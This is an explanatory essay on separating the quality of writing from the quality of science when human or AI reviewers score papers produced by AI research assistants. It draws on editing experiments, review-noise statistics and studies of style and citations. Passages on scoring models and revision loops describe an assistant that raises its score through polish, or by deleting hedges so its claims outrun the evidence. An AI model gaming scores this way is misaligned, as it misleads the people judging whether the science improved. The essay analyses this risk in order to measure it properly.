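# Separating presentation from substance when evaluating AI research assistants

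## What a reader's score of a research paper measures

An AI research assistant is an AI system that does part or all of a research project, from suggesting ideas to running experiments and writing the paper. People usually evaluate such a system by asking human or machine readers to score its papers. The score depends on both the research and the writing, so a higher score alone does not show whether the research is better, the writing is better, or both.

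Substance is the question, method, evidence and claims of a piece of research, including how strongly the evidence supports each claim. Presentation is the wording, order, length, format and tone in which an author reports that substance.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems up to June 2026, describes an overnight run by an assistant called ARIS. It carried out more than 20 experiments, cut unsupported claims and revised its draft through repeated reviews, and the draft's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. The new experiments and the removal of unsupported claims changed the substance, but repeated revision usually changes the prose as well, and no one knows how much of the 2.5-point rise came from each. An assistant that only polished sentences might have earned a good part of the rise, and a ranking by score would place it level with one that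 earned as much by adding a missing control experiment but left the prose clumsy.

### What the assistants produce and who grades it

Some assistants cover a single stage of research, such as finding literature or writing code, and a few cover nearly all of it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these few, the AI Scientist. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and takes notes on the results. It then fills in a conference paper template section by section. Kong and colleagues report that the AI Scientist has produced papers for about $15 each. Another system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in one 228-hour run.

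Panels of experts grade some AI-generated papers. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 human reviews of 140 papers from the system it describes. Other papers go through ordinary conference review. Yamada and colleagues submitted three to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it.

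Because expert time is scarce, many developers use an AI reviewer, a language model that reads a paper or proposal and returns a review and scores. The one built for The AI Scientist writes five reviews of each paper and then makes a final decision based on all five. Citations are another measure, but they take years to build up.

Most graders use the review forms of the big conferences. On the 2026 form for ICML, another leading machine learning conference, reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Other forms use scales that run to 10, so how much a one-point gain means depends on the form. Researchers therefore express gains in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from their average. If scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a paper with 6.5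 is one standard deviation above the average. When scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a paper from the middle of the ranking past about 8% of the others, and a gain of one standard deviation moves it past about 34%.

Some studies show judges two versions side by side instead of asking them to score one on a scale. If judges choose the edited version 75 times and the original 25 times, the preference ratio is 3 to 1. A ratio of 1 to 1 means no preference. The ratio measures how often one version wins, not by how much, so a tiny improvement that everybody notices can win almost every time.

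### From the research to the score

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from language models with ideas from human experts. They split the evaluation of an idea into three parts: the idea itself, the write-up that communicates it, and the experts' evaluation of the write-up. The experts could therefore judge an idea only through its write-up. Si and colleagues worried that human researchers might signal quality through small writing habits, such as adding more examples and implementation details, or through a livelier, less formal tone. So they gave all participants the same template and had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style before the experts saw it.

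The same chain applies to a finished paper, with the completed research in place of the idea, but the write-up can also leave out things the judge needs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of two AI research systems for faults such as data leakage (test data getting into training) and reporting only the best of many results. An auditor detected such faults with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscripts alone, and with 81.5% accuracy when given the records of the work itself. So even a judge who ignores style can grade only the substance that the paper includes.

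### A simple scoring model

A rough equation helps to keep track of all this:

score = a × substance + b × presentation + judge's bias + noise

The weights a and b are the number of points a judge adds for one more unit of substance and of presentation, respectively. The judge's bias is a general leniency or harshness that raises or lowers all of that judge's scores. Noise covers everything else that would differ on another day or with another reader. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) uses a similar equation to model journals, in which a paper's chance of endorsement rises with substance at one rate and changes with polish at another. The second rate can be zero or negative if reviewers distrust polish.

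Now suppose that judges score a set of drafts before and after an assistant has worked on them. If the same judges, or equally lenient ones, read both versions, their bias cancels. With enough readings the noise averages out. What remains is the assistant's measured gain:

gain = a × (change in substance) + b × (change in presentation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that substance and presentation each run from 1 to 4, with weights of a = 1.5 for substance and b = 0.6 for presentation. Leaving bias and noise aside, a draft with a 2 for each scores 3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2 points. An assistant that only edits lifts presentation to 3.5, which raises the score to 3.0 + 2.1 = 5.1, a gain of 0.9 points. A second assistant runs a better experiment, which raises substance by 0.6 and leaves presentation unchanged. This also raises the score by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points.

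The score can rise even when the science gets worse. Suppose the editing assistant also deletes a few cautious phrases, so that the paper claims more than its evidence supports and substance falls by 0.3. This lowers the score by 0.45 points, but the better prose still raises it by 0.9, for a net gain of 0.45.

If researchers choose which drafts the assistant works on, they may choose the promising ones. Random assignment prevents this. It makes the drafts with and without the assistant alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their mean scores is the effect of the assistant. But that effect is still the sum of the assistant's effects on substance and presentation. To separate the two, an evaluator has to hold one fixed, measure substance some other way, or vary them independently, as in a two-by-two trial that crosses old and new science with old and new prose.

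The mixture of substance and presentation in a score matters more when the score also guides revision. *AppliedScientist* (2026) studies a revision loop in which an AI reviewer comments on and scores each version of a paper. *AppliedScientist* warns that a stronger assistant does not make such a loop reliable if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes. An assistant revising for a higher score will tend to make the changes that raise it most easily, and for a language model those are often changes to the prose.

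### How large the terms are

Reviewers' scores are very noisy, so a good score on one paper is weak evidence about the assistant that wrote it. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a statistical model to the first-round ratings of more than 40,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They estimate that two ratings of the same paper correlate at only 0.19. When they simulated the conference again with new reviewers, 47% of the accepted papers were accepted a second time, compared with 32% if papers were accepted at random. For earlier years of ICLR, Huang (2026) estimates in *The Review Lottery* that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of decisions.

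Adding reviewers reduces noise but not b. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers share, which is sensible for their purpose, but if all the reviewers like crisp prose, that preference counts as quality. *APRES* (2026) finds that AI reviewers can agree with one another considerably more than human committees do. This suggests that their scores are less noisy, but it doesn't show whether they agree about substance or presentation.

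Ordinary review data can at best suggest the value of b. Bichler and Gopal analysed 150,634 ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026, comparing reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, a reviewer who scored presentation one point higher than another reviewer did also rated the paper about 0.2 standard deviations higher overall, after adjusting for the other sub-scores and the reviewer's confidence. That is roughly 40% of the figure for contribution, about the ratio of the invented weights above. The order is similar in the human reviews of FARS papers, for which *FARS* reports correlations with the overall rating of 0.74 for contribution, 0.65 for soundness and 0.45 for presentation.

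Such a figure does not measure the value of an edit, because the reviewers whom Bichler and Gopal compared were reading the same text and differed only in their opinions of its presentation. Bichler and Gopal also point out that a reviewer who likes a paper may give it higher scores in every category. Cleaner evidence comes from changing the prose and comparing the scores, as in a language-editing experiment in which economists rated the edited papers higher.

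Comparisons between assistants can also fail to separate presentation from soundness. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) lists average scores for six AI research systems, based on two to ten papers from each. The systems rank in the same order by soundness, presentation and overall rating, except for a tie at the top in presentation. Because soundness and presentation rise together, we can't tell from the table which of them accounts for the overall ratings.

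The linear equation is also a simplification. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted a more flexible model to 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that reviewers do not simply add up weighted criteria. One more point on a single criterion was associated with an increase of about 0.4 points in the overall score when the other criteria stood at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points when they stood at 3 or 4. If edits behave the same way, an editing assistant will look about three times as useful on strong drafts as on weak ones. The weights a and b are best treated as averages for a particular set of papers and judges.

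### Why the line is not sharp

Good writing deserves some credit in a reader's score, even though presentation can also distort that score. A reader who cannot work out what a paper claims cannot check the claim. The large machine learning conferences also treat clarity as a merit in its own right. NeurIPS lists it among its four criteria, with quality, significance and originality, and according to its 2026 guidelines, a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. ICML allows reviewers to reject a paper that is too poorly written for them to understand its key claims.

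Clear writing therefore adds b points and also makes the judge's reading of the substance more accurate. On a weak paper, that greater accuracy ought to lower the score, because a missing control is easier to notice when the experiment is described plainly. Polish alone makes a paper more pleasant or impressive without making it easier to check. Clarity and polish are hard to tell apart in practice, and a single rating for presentation includes both. ICML's rating also covers how well the paper explains its relation to earlier work, which is partly substance.

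Individual edits can also be hard to classify. Moving an experiment's settings from an appendix into the main text changes the presentation. Adding settings that the draft never gave provides new information about the method, so an evaluator should count it as a change in the substance reported, even though it involves no new experiments.

Hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that weaken a claim, are even harder to classify as presentation or substance. An editor can drop the hedge from "we would suggest that the method is simple" because it is there for politeness. But the "may" in "the method may improve accuracy on small datasets" could be either a habit of style or an exact report of what two trial runs on one dataset support. If it is the latter, deleting "may" changes the claim. The same goes for boosters such as "clearly" and "robust", which strengthen a claim. Only someone who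 compares the sentence with the evidence can tell whether an edit changes the substance or just the presentation.

### Is the paper better, or is the science better?

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A researcher choosing a writing tool wants a better paper, so the editing assistant's 0.9 points are a benefit, at least where they come from clarity, and need not be subtracted. But those points are measurement error for a funder deciding whether to let an assistant run experiments, or a forecaster asking how soon AI will speed up research, because both want to know whether the science is better. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) accordingly grades AI-written papers separately for presentation and for hallucination, meaning content that the system has made up.

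Yamada and colleagues found that papers written by The AI Scientist scored higher when it used a more recent language model, and they took this as a strong sign that future versions will be substantially more capable. The scores came from their Automated Reviewer, which they had checked against human decisions at ICLR. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS. But a reviewer that successfully imitates human decisions will probably also give presentation whatever weight humans give it. Newer models probably write better as well as run better experiments, so the upward trend is good evidence that the papers improved but weaker evidence that the science improved as much.

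## How better writing changes experts' judgements

An experimenter can measure how much experts reward presentation by changing a paper's prose, leaving its science alone and seeing whether the ratings change. Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) did this in *Writing matters* with 30 papers by economics PhD students at New Zealand universities. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper. One worked on the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and the other then polished the sentences. The student checked that the edits hadn't changed the paper's meaning.

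Thirty economists, all with PhDs and experience as referees, then judged ten papers each, five in the original version and five in the edited one. None of them saw both versions of the same paper or knew that any of the papers had been edited. Eighteen writing experts, such as copywriters and technical writers, judged the quality of the writing in the same way. Only 6 of the 30 economists later guessed that the research was about writing.

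The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations (SD) better written, or 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also found them freer of mistakes (0.67 SD), clearer about their key messages (0.58 SD), easier to read (0.53 SD) and more concise (0.50 SD). The economists rated the edited papers' overall quality 0.20 SD (0.4 points) higher, a third of the increase in the writing rating. They said they had a 58.8% chance of accepting the original papers for a general economics conference, and this rose by 8.4 percentage points for the edited versions.

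The table gives the main effects of editing for all 30 papers, then separately for the half that was worse written before editing and the half that was better written. The brackets show whether each effect is statistically significant at the 1% or 5% level. An effect is significant at the 5% level if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when editing made no difference. "Not sig." means the effect is not significant at the 5% level.

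| Judgement | All papers | Badly written originals | Well-written originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experts: quality of writing | +0.60 SD (1%) | +1.04 SD (1%) | +0.17 SD (not sig.) |
| Economists: overall quality | +0.20 SD (5%) | +0.29 SD (5%) | +0.12 SD (not sig.) |
| Economists: would accept for a conference | +8.4 points (1%) | +11.1 points (5%) | +5.8 points (not sig.) |
| Economists: a good journal will publish it | +4.1 points (5%) | +5.1 points (not sig.) | +3.0 points (not sig.) |
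| Economists: would reject without review | −5.1 points (not sig.) | −6.0 points (not sig.) | −4.2 points (not sig.) |
| Economists: quality of writing | +0.20 SD (not sig.) | +0.40 SD (1%) | −0.01 SD (not sig.) |

With several outcomes, one might look significant by luck. But Feld and colleagues also tested the four academic judgements together, and results like these would arise only about 1% of the time if editing affected none of them. So editing very probably helped. The size of the effect is less certain. The standard error of the effect on overall quality is 0.095 SD, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.39 SD, or from almost nothing to about twice the headline figure.

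The experiment gives a rough value for the weight on presentation in the simple scoring model, where a score is the weighted sum of substance and presentation. Improving the writing by 0.6 SD raised the score by 0.2 SD, so the weight is about a third when both are measured in standard deviations. However, the economists' own ratings of the writing rose by only 0.20 SD, much less than the writing experts' ratings did. The economists may have credited part of the improvement in the prose to the economics.

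The evidence that editing helps badly written papers more is weaker than it looks from the table. The gap between the two groups is not significant for any of the four academic judgements (p-values from 0.35 to 0.81). The gap in the writing experts' ratings is significant, with gains of 1.04 SD for the badly written papers and 0.17 SD for the others. But it is probably too large, because Feld and colleagues used these experts' ratings of the originals both to sort the papers and to measure the improvement. A paper that happened to get three harsh readers would be put in the badly written group, and would then seem to improve when other readers judged the edited version. The economists' ratings don't have this problem because they weren't used to sort the papers.

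### Four and a half minutes per paper

Feld and colleagues asked the economists to spend about eight minutes on each paper, and suggested reading the abstract and introduction and skimming the rest. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes. The editors had followed a guideline to concentrate on the title, abstract and introduction, which was meant to help an expert with ten minutes to spare. Most of their editing was therefore on the pages that the economists read.

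Some of the 0.2 SD gain probably came from making the findings easier to reach and some from smoother prose, and the experiment can't separate the two. Under the guideline, the abstract should state the research question, the method and the main findings, and the results section should open with the main results. If a student had left the main finding for page 20, an economist reading the original might never have reached it. An economist reading the edited version would see more of the paper's substance, even though the substance had not changed.

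The editors also deleted hedges that seemed unnecessary, such as "fairly" and "I would argue", and kept those that readers needed to understand a claim correctly. The editors were not economists, so they relied on the students to catch changes of meaning. A student may not object strongly to edits that make the paper sound more certain. Feld and colleagues did check that the students had left the content alone, and most of the deleted hedges probably affected only the style. Still, a few claims may have become slightly stronger.

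Better writing would probably have a smaller effect if reviewers read for longer, though Feld and colleagues did not vary the reading time. Reviewers normally take far more than five minutes; 125 surgeons who review for journals reported a median of two hours per manuscript. A referee who works through the methods and tables can judge more than the introduction and will eventually find a buried result, which should shrink the effect. Clear prose might also expose a weak design and so lower some scores. On the other hand, clumsy prose is more tiring over 40 pages than over two, and a referee who cannot follow the main argument may reject the paper. Feld and colleagues regard their results as most informative about quick decisions, such as choosing papers for a conference or rejecting a submission without sending it to referees.

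Even there, the economists were only saying what they would do, and their answers did not affect a real conference. Field evidence is scarce. In January 2026, Boudreau reviewed randomized experiments inside working peer-review systems and found little causal research of any kind on scientific evaluation.

Lines and Ross, two of the three authors, work for Write Limited, the consultancy that received NZD 7,500 for editing the papers. The firm benefits from a finding that editing helps. This interest had little chance to influence the ratings, because the team registered its plan in advance, assigned the papers at random and published its data, and the judges did not know about the editing. But it may have made the editors more careful than usual. The students were also good candidates for help, since only 4 of the 22 were native speakers of English.

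### When simpler writing lowered the ratings

An older experiment suggests the opposite. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) tested the Dr. Fox hypothesis that experts think more highly of an author in their own field when they cannot understand the text. The name comes from an actor who posed as Dr. Fox, with an invented biography, and lectured to 55 psychologists, educators and other professionals. None of them noticed that the lecture was nonsense.

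Armstrong simplified the concluding sections of four papers from management journals by cutting unnecessary words, replacing difficult ones and splitting long sentences. For two of the papers, he also made a harder-to-read version by doing the reverse. Thirty-two management professors read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research on a scale from 1 to 7.

Professors rated the original passages 4.1 on average and the simplified ones 3.3, a significant difference at the 5% level. Much of the difference came from one passage, which fell from 4.6 to 2.9, while the other three fell by between 0.1 and 0.7. For the two passages that also had a harder version, the professors rated the original highest (3.9 against 3.6, and 4.3 against 4.1), whereas the Dr. Fox hypothesis predicts that the hardest version would do best. Armstrong called the support for the hypothesis modest.

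His experiment was much smaller than the one in economics, with four texts instead of 30. He rewrote the texts himself, and one came from his own work. The professors saw only a conclusion, without the method or the results, so they had to judge how competent the research was from little except the tone. Feld and colleagues add that attitudes have changed since 1980, as plain language has gained supporters and legal backing.

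The size of the edits seems to me a better explanation than changing attitudes.

Armstrong's rewriting lowered the Gunning Fog index, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, by six to seven years. By his account, the simplified passages were much easier to read than even the easiest management journals. Feld's editors lowered a similar measure by 0.6 years, from 15.3 to 14.7, and the edited papers still read like economics. The management professors may have mistaken the simplified passages for popular summaries or the work of someone who didn't know the field. If so, making a text clearer would raise its ratings until it no longer had the style its readers expect, and then lower them. Both results fit this explanation, but neither experiment tested it.

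Simple words alone probably aren't the problem. *From complexity to clarity* describes research in which people thought scientists were more intelligent when the scientists used simple words, such as "job" instead of "occupation".

### Grammar, tone and confidence

Feld's editors changed structure and sentences together, so a test of grammar alone is a useful complement. For *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) prepared two versions of four abstracts about speech and language research. One version followed the usual standards of academic English. To make the other, one native speaker of Chinese translated the abstract into Chinese and a second translated it back. The team then corrected any errors about the research and made sure that the English was unidiomatic but comprehensible. The versions differed in details such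 as "development of tone" versus "development of the tone".

In an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, scholars rated abstracts lower for scientific quality when the English was unidiomatic. The difference was just significant in the planned analysis (p = 0.048), but not when the researchers excluded people who had not finished (p = 0.18) or compared only the two abstracts that had appeared in both versions (p = 0.21). They call the result statistically inconclusive. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, and a survey error meant that half the participants saw all four in standard English. The researchers also did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well. The difference is in the same direction as in the economists' ratings, but the experiment adds little evidence on its own.

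Some reviewers can tell bad English from bad science, at least in their comments. *Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation* quotes reviews of a manuscript whose science three reviewers considered potentially transformative, although some of the reviewers called the text "basically unreadable". The writing may still have influenced their recommendations.

A simulated review by the 125 surgeons also tested the effect of tone. Researchers took ten papers from the *Journal of Bone & Joint Surgery* and wrote four abstracts for each, in a technical, a scientific, a promotional and a dispassionate style. Each surgeon rated one randomly chosen version of each abstract on the journal's own scale. The technical style did best and the promotional style worst. Style explained only 2.7% of the variance in recommendations to accept, but this implies that a style one standard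 deviation better than average raises the odds of acceptance by about a third. That estimate is very imprecise because there were only four styles, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to over 90%.

The surgeons' preference for technical language is closer to Armstrong's result than to Feld's, which is a reason not to treat "better writing" as one thing. An editor can change a paper's presentation by making the argument easier to follow or by making the paper sound more exciting, and experts seem to reward the first more than the second.

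Clearer prose might raise ratings because readers understand the work better, or only because they feel that they do. In *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding*, Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues (2021) measured both understanding and confidence. They wrote abstracts on social anxiety, solar cells and populist politics at four levels of difficulty and gave them to 170 third-year science undergraduates. The students rated their confidence that they had understood, then answered multiple-choice questions about the research's purpose and main message.

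Average confidence rose with each easier version, from 49% for the hardest to 55%, 58% and 62%. The share of correct answers fell from 48% to 41% and 39%, then rose to 58% for the easiest version. Students who read the second-easiest version were therefore nine points more confident than those who read the hardest, but did no better on the questions. The dip in the middle may well be noise, and Ryba and colleagues found a significant improvement in understanding across all four versions (p = 0.027). But nearly all of that improvement came from the easiest version, which was less than half as long as the hardest (110 words against 230) and had none of its four hedges. It is hard to say whether the clearer style or the shorter text caused the improvement.

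Experts know more than undergraduates and may be less likely to think they understand a paper when they don't. But judges who feel sure they understand a paper could well rate it higher, so an edit that raises their confidence without improving their understanding would distort the score.

### When a language model writes the abstract

An AI research assistant often writes the first draft, which people then edit. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in a randomized trial with abstracts of 45 computer science papers from 2024. Each paper had two abstracts, the published one and one that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, wrote from extracts of the paper. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to act as authors, and later excluded three whose responses were malformed. Each author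 edited three abstracts, either all published or all written by GPT-4o, and only some authors were told which. Authors could earn a $15 bonus if their abstract persuaded the reviewers.

Three reviewers then compared each of the 891 edited abstracts with the published one, without knowing where the text had come from. They used a slider that started at 50 and ran from 0 (worse than the original) to 100 (better). A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept the edited abstract, which needed at least two votes.

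| Source of the abstract | Did the author know the source? | Average edit, in characters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Authors who did not know whether an abstract came from a person or AI changed the AI text less than the human text and rated it more readable (73 against 68 out of 100). Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily. Authors changed human abstracts significantly less when they knew people had written them. They also changed AI abstracts less when they knew the source, but this drop was smaller and not significant. Hazra and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when authors knew the source.

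None of the differences in acceptance is statistically significant. The largest, between AI abstracts with and without disclosure to the author, has a p-value of 0.081. But the trial was too small to show that the source makes no difference. With about 220 abstracts in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points, which is about the size of editing's effect on the economists' conference decisions.

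Reviewers "accepted" an abstract on its exposition alone, because they knew that both abstracts described the same research. In the human groups, the authors had started from the published abstract, so an untouched copy should have scored exactly 50 and failed, and only an improved one should have passed. But the acceptance rate of 73% may overstate how many authors improved the text. The reviewers were asked whether the edited abstract did "adequate justice" to the research, and many may have moved the slider up simply to say yes. The trial had no group of unedited abstracts that could settle this. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a follow-up with the same 45 pairs of abstracts, describes the outcomes of the human editing as poor.

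The safest conclusion from the trial is that a 2024 model could write an abstract that, after light editing, reviewers accepted about as often as edited versions of the published one. Competent prose for the abstract, a paper's most-read paragraph, has therefore been easy to produce for some time.

### What prose alone can earn

A reasonable first guess is that an assistant that only improves the writing will raise human experts' ratings by 0.2 SD. If a trial of an AI research assistant finds a gain of that size, the assistant has achieved about what two editors did in six hours without changing the economics, so the gain is not evidence of better science unless the trial also controlled for the prose. A gain of 0.5 SD is more impressive, but poor starting drafts could still explain it, since the confidence interval for the badly written economics papers reaches about 0.56 SD. A gain of 1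 SD would be hard to explain by editing alone, at least with judges like these.

The choice of starting drafts can therefore change the result as much as the choice of assistant. Suppose one developer tests an editing assistant on rough drafts by students writing in a second language, and another tests the same assistant on drafts by experienced authors. The first developer might report a gain of 0.3 SD and the second 0.1 SD, based on the economists' ratings.

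Editing by a language model may raise experts' judgements more or less than editing by humans does. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026), 20 domain experts found scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a language model had revised them. A model can also polish every page, whereas Feld's editors spent most of their six hours on the opening ones. But in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edited abstracts, and both reliably improved individual sentences but struggled to organize the whole. Restructuring was half of what the human editors did, and it may have been the more valuable half for a hurried reader. Newer models have since replaced both, and they may be better at restructuring.

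An effect of 0.2 SD is also easy to miss. Feld and colleagues needed 300 ratings to detect it, even after adjusting for differences between papers and between judges. A comparison with ten papers per AI system is far too small to detect such an advantage, but the advantage would still affect the scores and could decide a close ranking.

An assistant's prose can also lower its score. The surgeons liked promotional abstracts least. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex language was associated with less success in publication for manuscripts written with a model's help, but not for those written without it.

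## Writing style, citations and the loss of polish as a signal

Good prose may well sway an economist who spends four and a half minutes on a paper. Many studies find that papers in some styles also receive more citations than others, even though researchers often decide to cite a paper years later. The studies disagree about which styles, and nearly all of the evidence is correlational.

### Do better-written papers receive more citations?

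Studies of writing style and citations usually measure some feature of published papers' wording and compare it with the papers' citation counts. Freeling, Doubleday and Connell (2019) did this with a score for reader-friendly writing. According to *Journal watch*, a review column for medical writers, the highly cited articles were short, used the first person, gave findings a setting (such as "in the world's oceans"), linked ideas with conjunctions and avoided too many acronyms. The sample was small, according to the column, and the score needs better validation.

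The Center for Global Development's *Write Your Economics Papers More Clearly. It Pays Off in Influence* (2019) describes two studies that linked readability to citations. In one, papers in the *American Economic Review* with the least readable introductions received significantly fewer citations, even after adjustment for whether an author worked at an elite university or had won a Nobel prize. In the other, papers in *Economics Letters* with more readable abstracts received more citations. *Narrative Style Influences Citation Frequency in Climate Change Science* (2016) found more citations for articles with a more narrative style, including sensory language and direct appeals to the reader.

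Martínez and Mammola (2021) studied jargon in 21,486 papers about caves. *Jargon in Science* explains that they chose caves because anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists all work there, and each group brings its own terms. Daily Nous' *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy* (2021) reports that papers with a higher proportion of jargon in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations. But papers on narrow subjects also tend to use more jargon. A description of one genus of cave beetle needs more technical terms than a survey of cave ecosystems, and fewer people have reason to cite it.

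*Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (2015) contradicts much of this. It tested common writing advice on abstracts from several disciplines, for example by checking whether an abstract was shorter than is typical for its journal. Half of the usual suggestions, including the most common ones about brevity and clarity, were associated with significantly fewer citations. Perhaps longer abstracts contain more results and search terms, so more researchers find them. If so, the extra citations come from reporting more substance, and the advice about clear sentences may still be sound.

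Estimates of how writing style affects citations also depend on whether a study adjusts for the journal. *Write better, publish better* (Marino Fages, 2020) found that more readable economics working papers were more likely to end up in higher-ranked journals, which have more readers. A study that compares papers only within the same journal therefore misses any citations a paper gains because good writing got it into a better journal. A study that ignores the journal counts those citations, but if the best economists also write more clearly, it attributes to style some citations that their research earned.

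Veresoglou and Agathokleous (2026), in *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology*, give a similar warning about their own results. Native English speakers may prefer certain ways of writing and also receive more citations for reasons unrelated to those preferences. The authors say only experiments that manipulate the language could rule this out.

A publisher could run such an experiment by having editors improve a random half of its accepted papers and counting citations several years later. The trial would need many papers because citation counts are very uneven. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations in three years and 1.3% receive more than 50, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020). If the logarithm of the count had a standard deviation of 1, the trial would need about 1,700 papers in each group for an 80%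 chance of detecting a 10% increase in citations.

### Small words and promotional words

In *Style, content, and the success of ideas*, Boghrati, Berger and Packard (2023) tried to separate style from content by looking only at function words, such as "the", "we", "has" and "on", which carry little meaning alone. They analysed 28,774 articles from leading journals in five social sciences. Their models adjusted for factors including the journal, year, length, number of authors, number of references and mixture of 80 topics.

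The main model explained 20.8% of the variation in citations without function words and 21.7% with them. A neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns, went from 20.9% to 23.4%. Boghrati and colleagues describe these gains as 4 to 11% of the variance explained, which is only about 1 to 2.5% of all the variation in citations. Function words in the abstract alone added nothing, which is a minor problem for the many studies that look only at abstracts.

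Papers received more citations when they used the present tense, and when their opening sections used "I" or "we" and had fewer articles and prepositions, which Boghrati and colleagues treat as a sign of simplicity. In the methods and results, the first person was associated with fewer citations. Boghrati and colleagues adjusted for topic, which removes some differences in content, but they concede that they did not measure the quality or novelty of the ideas.

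They also ran experiments, which come closer to showing cause. In one, 185 online participants read a single sentence saying that either "results" or "we" reveal a cheaper way to produce clean energy. They rated the research more important with "we" (6.15 against 5.76 on a seven-point scale) and more likely to have an impact (5.97 against 5.39). In another, 234 participants read that a drug either "had achieved" or "has achieved" a 15% reduction in cancer cells, and rated the "has achieved" version 0.37 points more important. Style and claim are hard to separate in this second experiment, because "had achieved" can suggest that the reduction didn't last. These experiments show that tiny changes in wording can affect a layperson's first impression, but researchers deciding what to cite have usually seen more than one sentence.

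Boosters have a more obvious purpose. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted uses of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", in grant proposals. They studied 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, and 3,210 from one American university to two US government funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs included rejected proposals.

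At the Danish foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the least promotional language to 21% for those with the most, after adjustment for the applicant's record and other factors. The median proposal, in which 1% of the words were promotional, had an estimated chance of 14.8%. At 2%, which means about 29 more promotional words in a proposal of average length, the estimated chance was roughly 20%. A standard readability score had little or no relation to funding.

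Part of the link between promotional words and funding success probably reflects substance. The list includes "first", "largest", "reproducible" and "interdisciplinary", which an applicant with a weaker project perhaps can't use truthfully. Peng and colleagues also found that more promotional proposals combined earlier work in more unusual ways, which was their measure of innovativeness. That measure did not predict funding, so it can't explain the link, though other merits might.

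Peng and colleagues also report that promotional language predicts "citation impact", but they measured this by the impact factors of the journals in which the funded researchers later published. The papers were too recent for citation counts. An increase from 1% to 2% in the share of promotional words was associated with a rise in the average impact factor from 6.9 to 8.6.

Their computer experiment replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and changed nothing else. Replacing all of them made about 90% of the American proposals less positive in tone. The tone was scored by SciBERT, a language model, and no reviewer read the altered proposals. The result therefore confirms that promotional words sound positive, which is nearly true by definition. Some replacements also weakened the claim, as when "a revolutionary innovation" became "a different innovation".

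By contrast, the surgeons disliked promotional abstracts. Peng and colleagues say their findings may apply only to grants. Readers can compare a paper's promotional language with its results, but a proposal has to promise results in advance.

### What a citation count can certify

Citations would be a poor test of whether a paper's claims are true even if style had no effect on them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked up the citations of 80 papers whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate in three large projects. According to Times Higher Education, papers that failed to replicate received on average 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reports a longer-run gap of 153 citations. Among papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the eight that failed to replicate received 38 to 44 more citations a year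 than the 13 that replicated.

With so few papers and such uneven citation counts, a few famous papers that failed to replicate could account for much of the gap. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concluded that citations do not predict replicability. The findings therefore disagree on whether the relation is negative or absent, but neither is the positive relation an evaluator would need to use citations as a sign of truth.

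Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to interesting results, according to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*. Those results then attract citations, and more of them turn out to be wrong. This explanation rests on the substance of a paper, including its surprising claim and the thin evidence for it, rather than on its prose.

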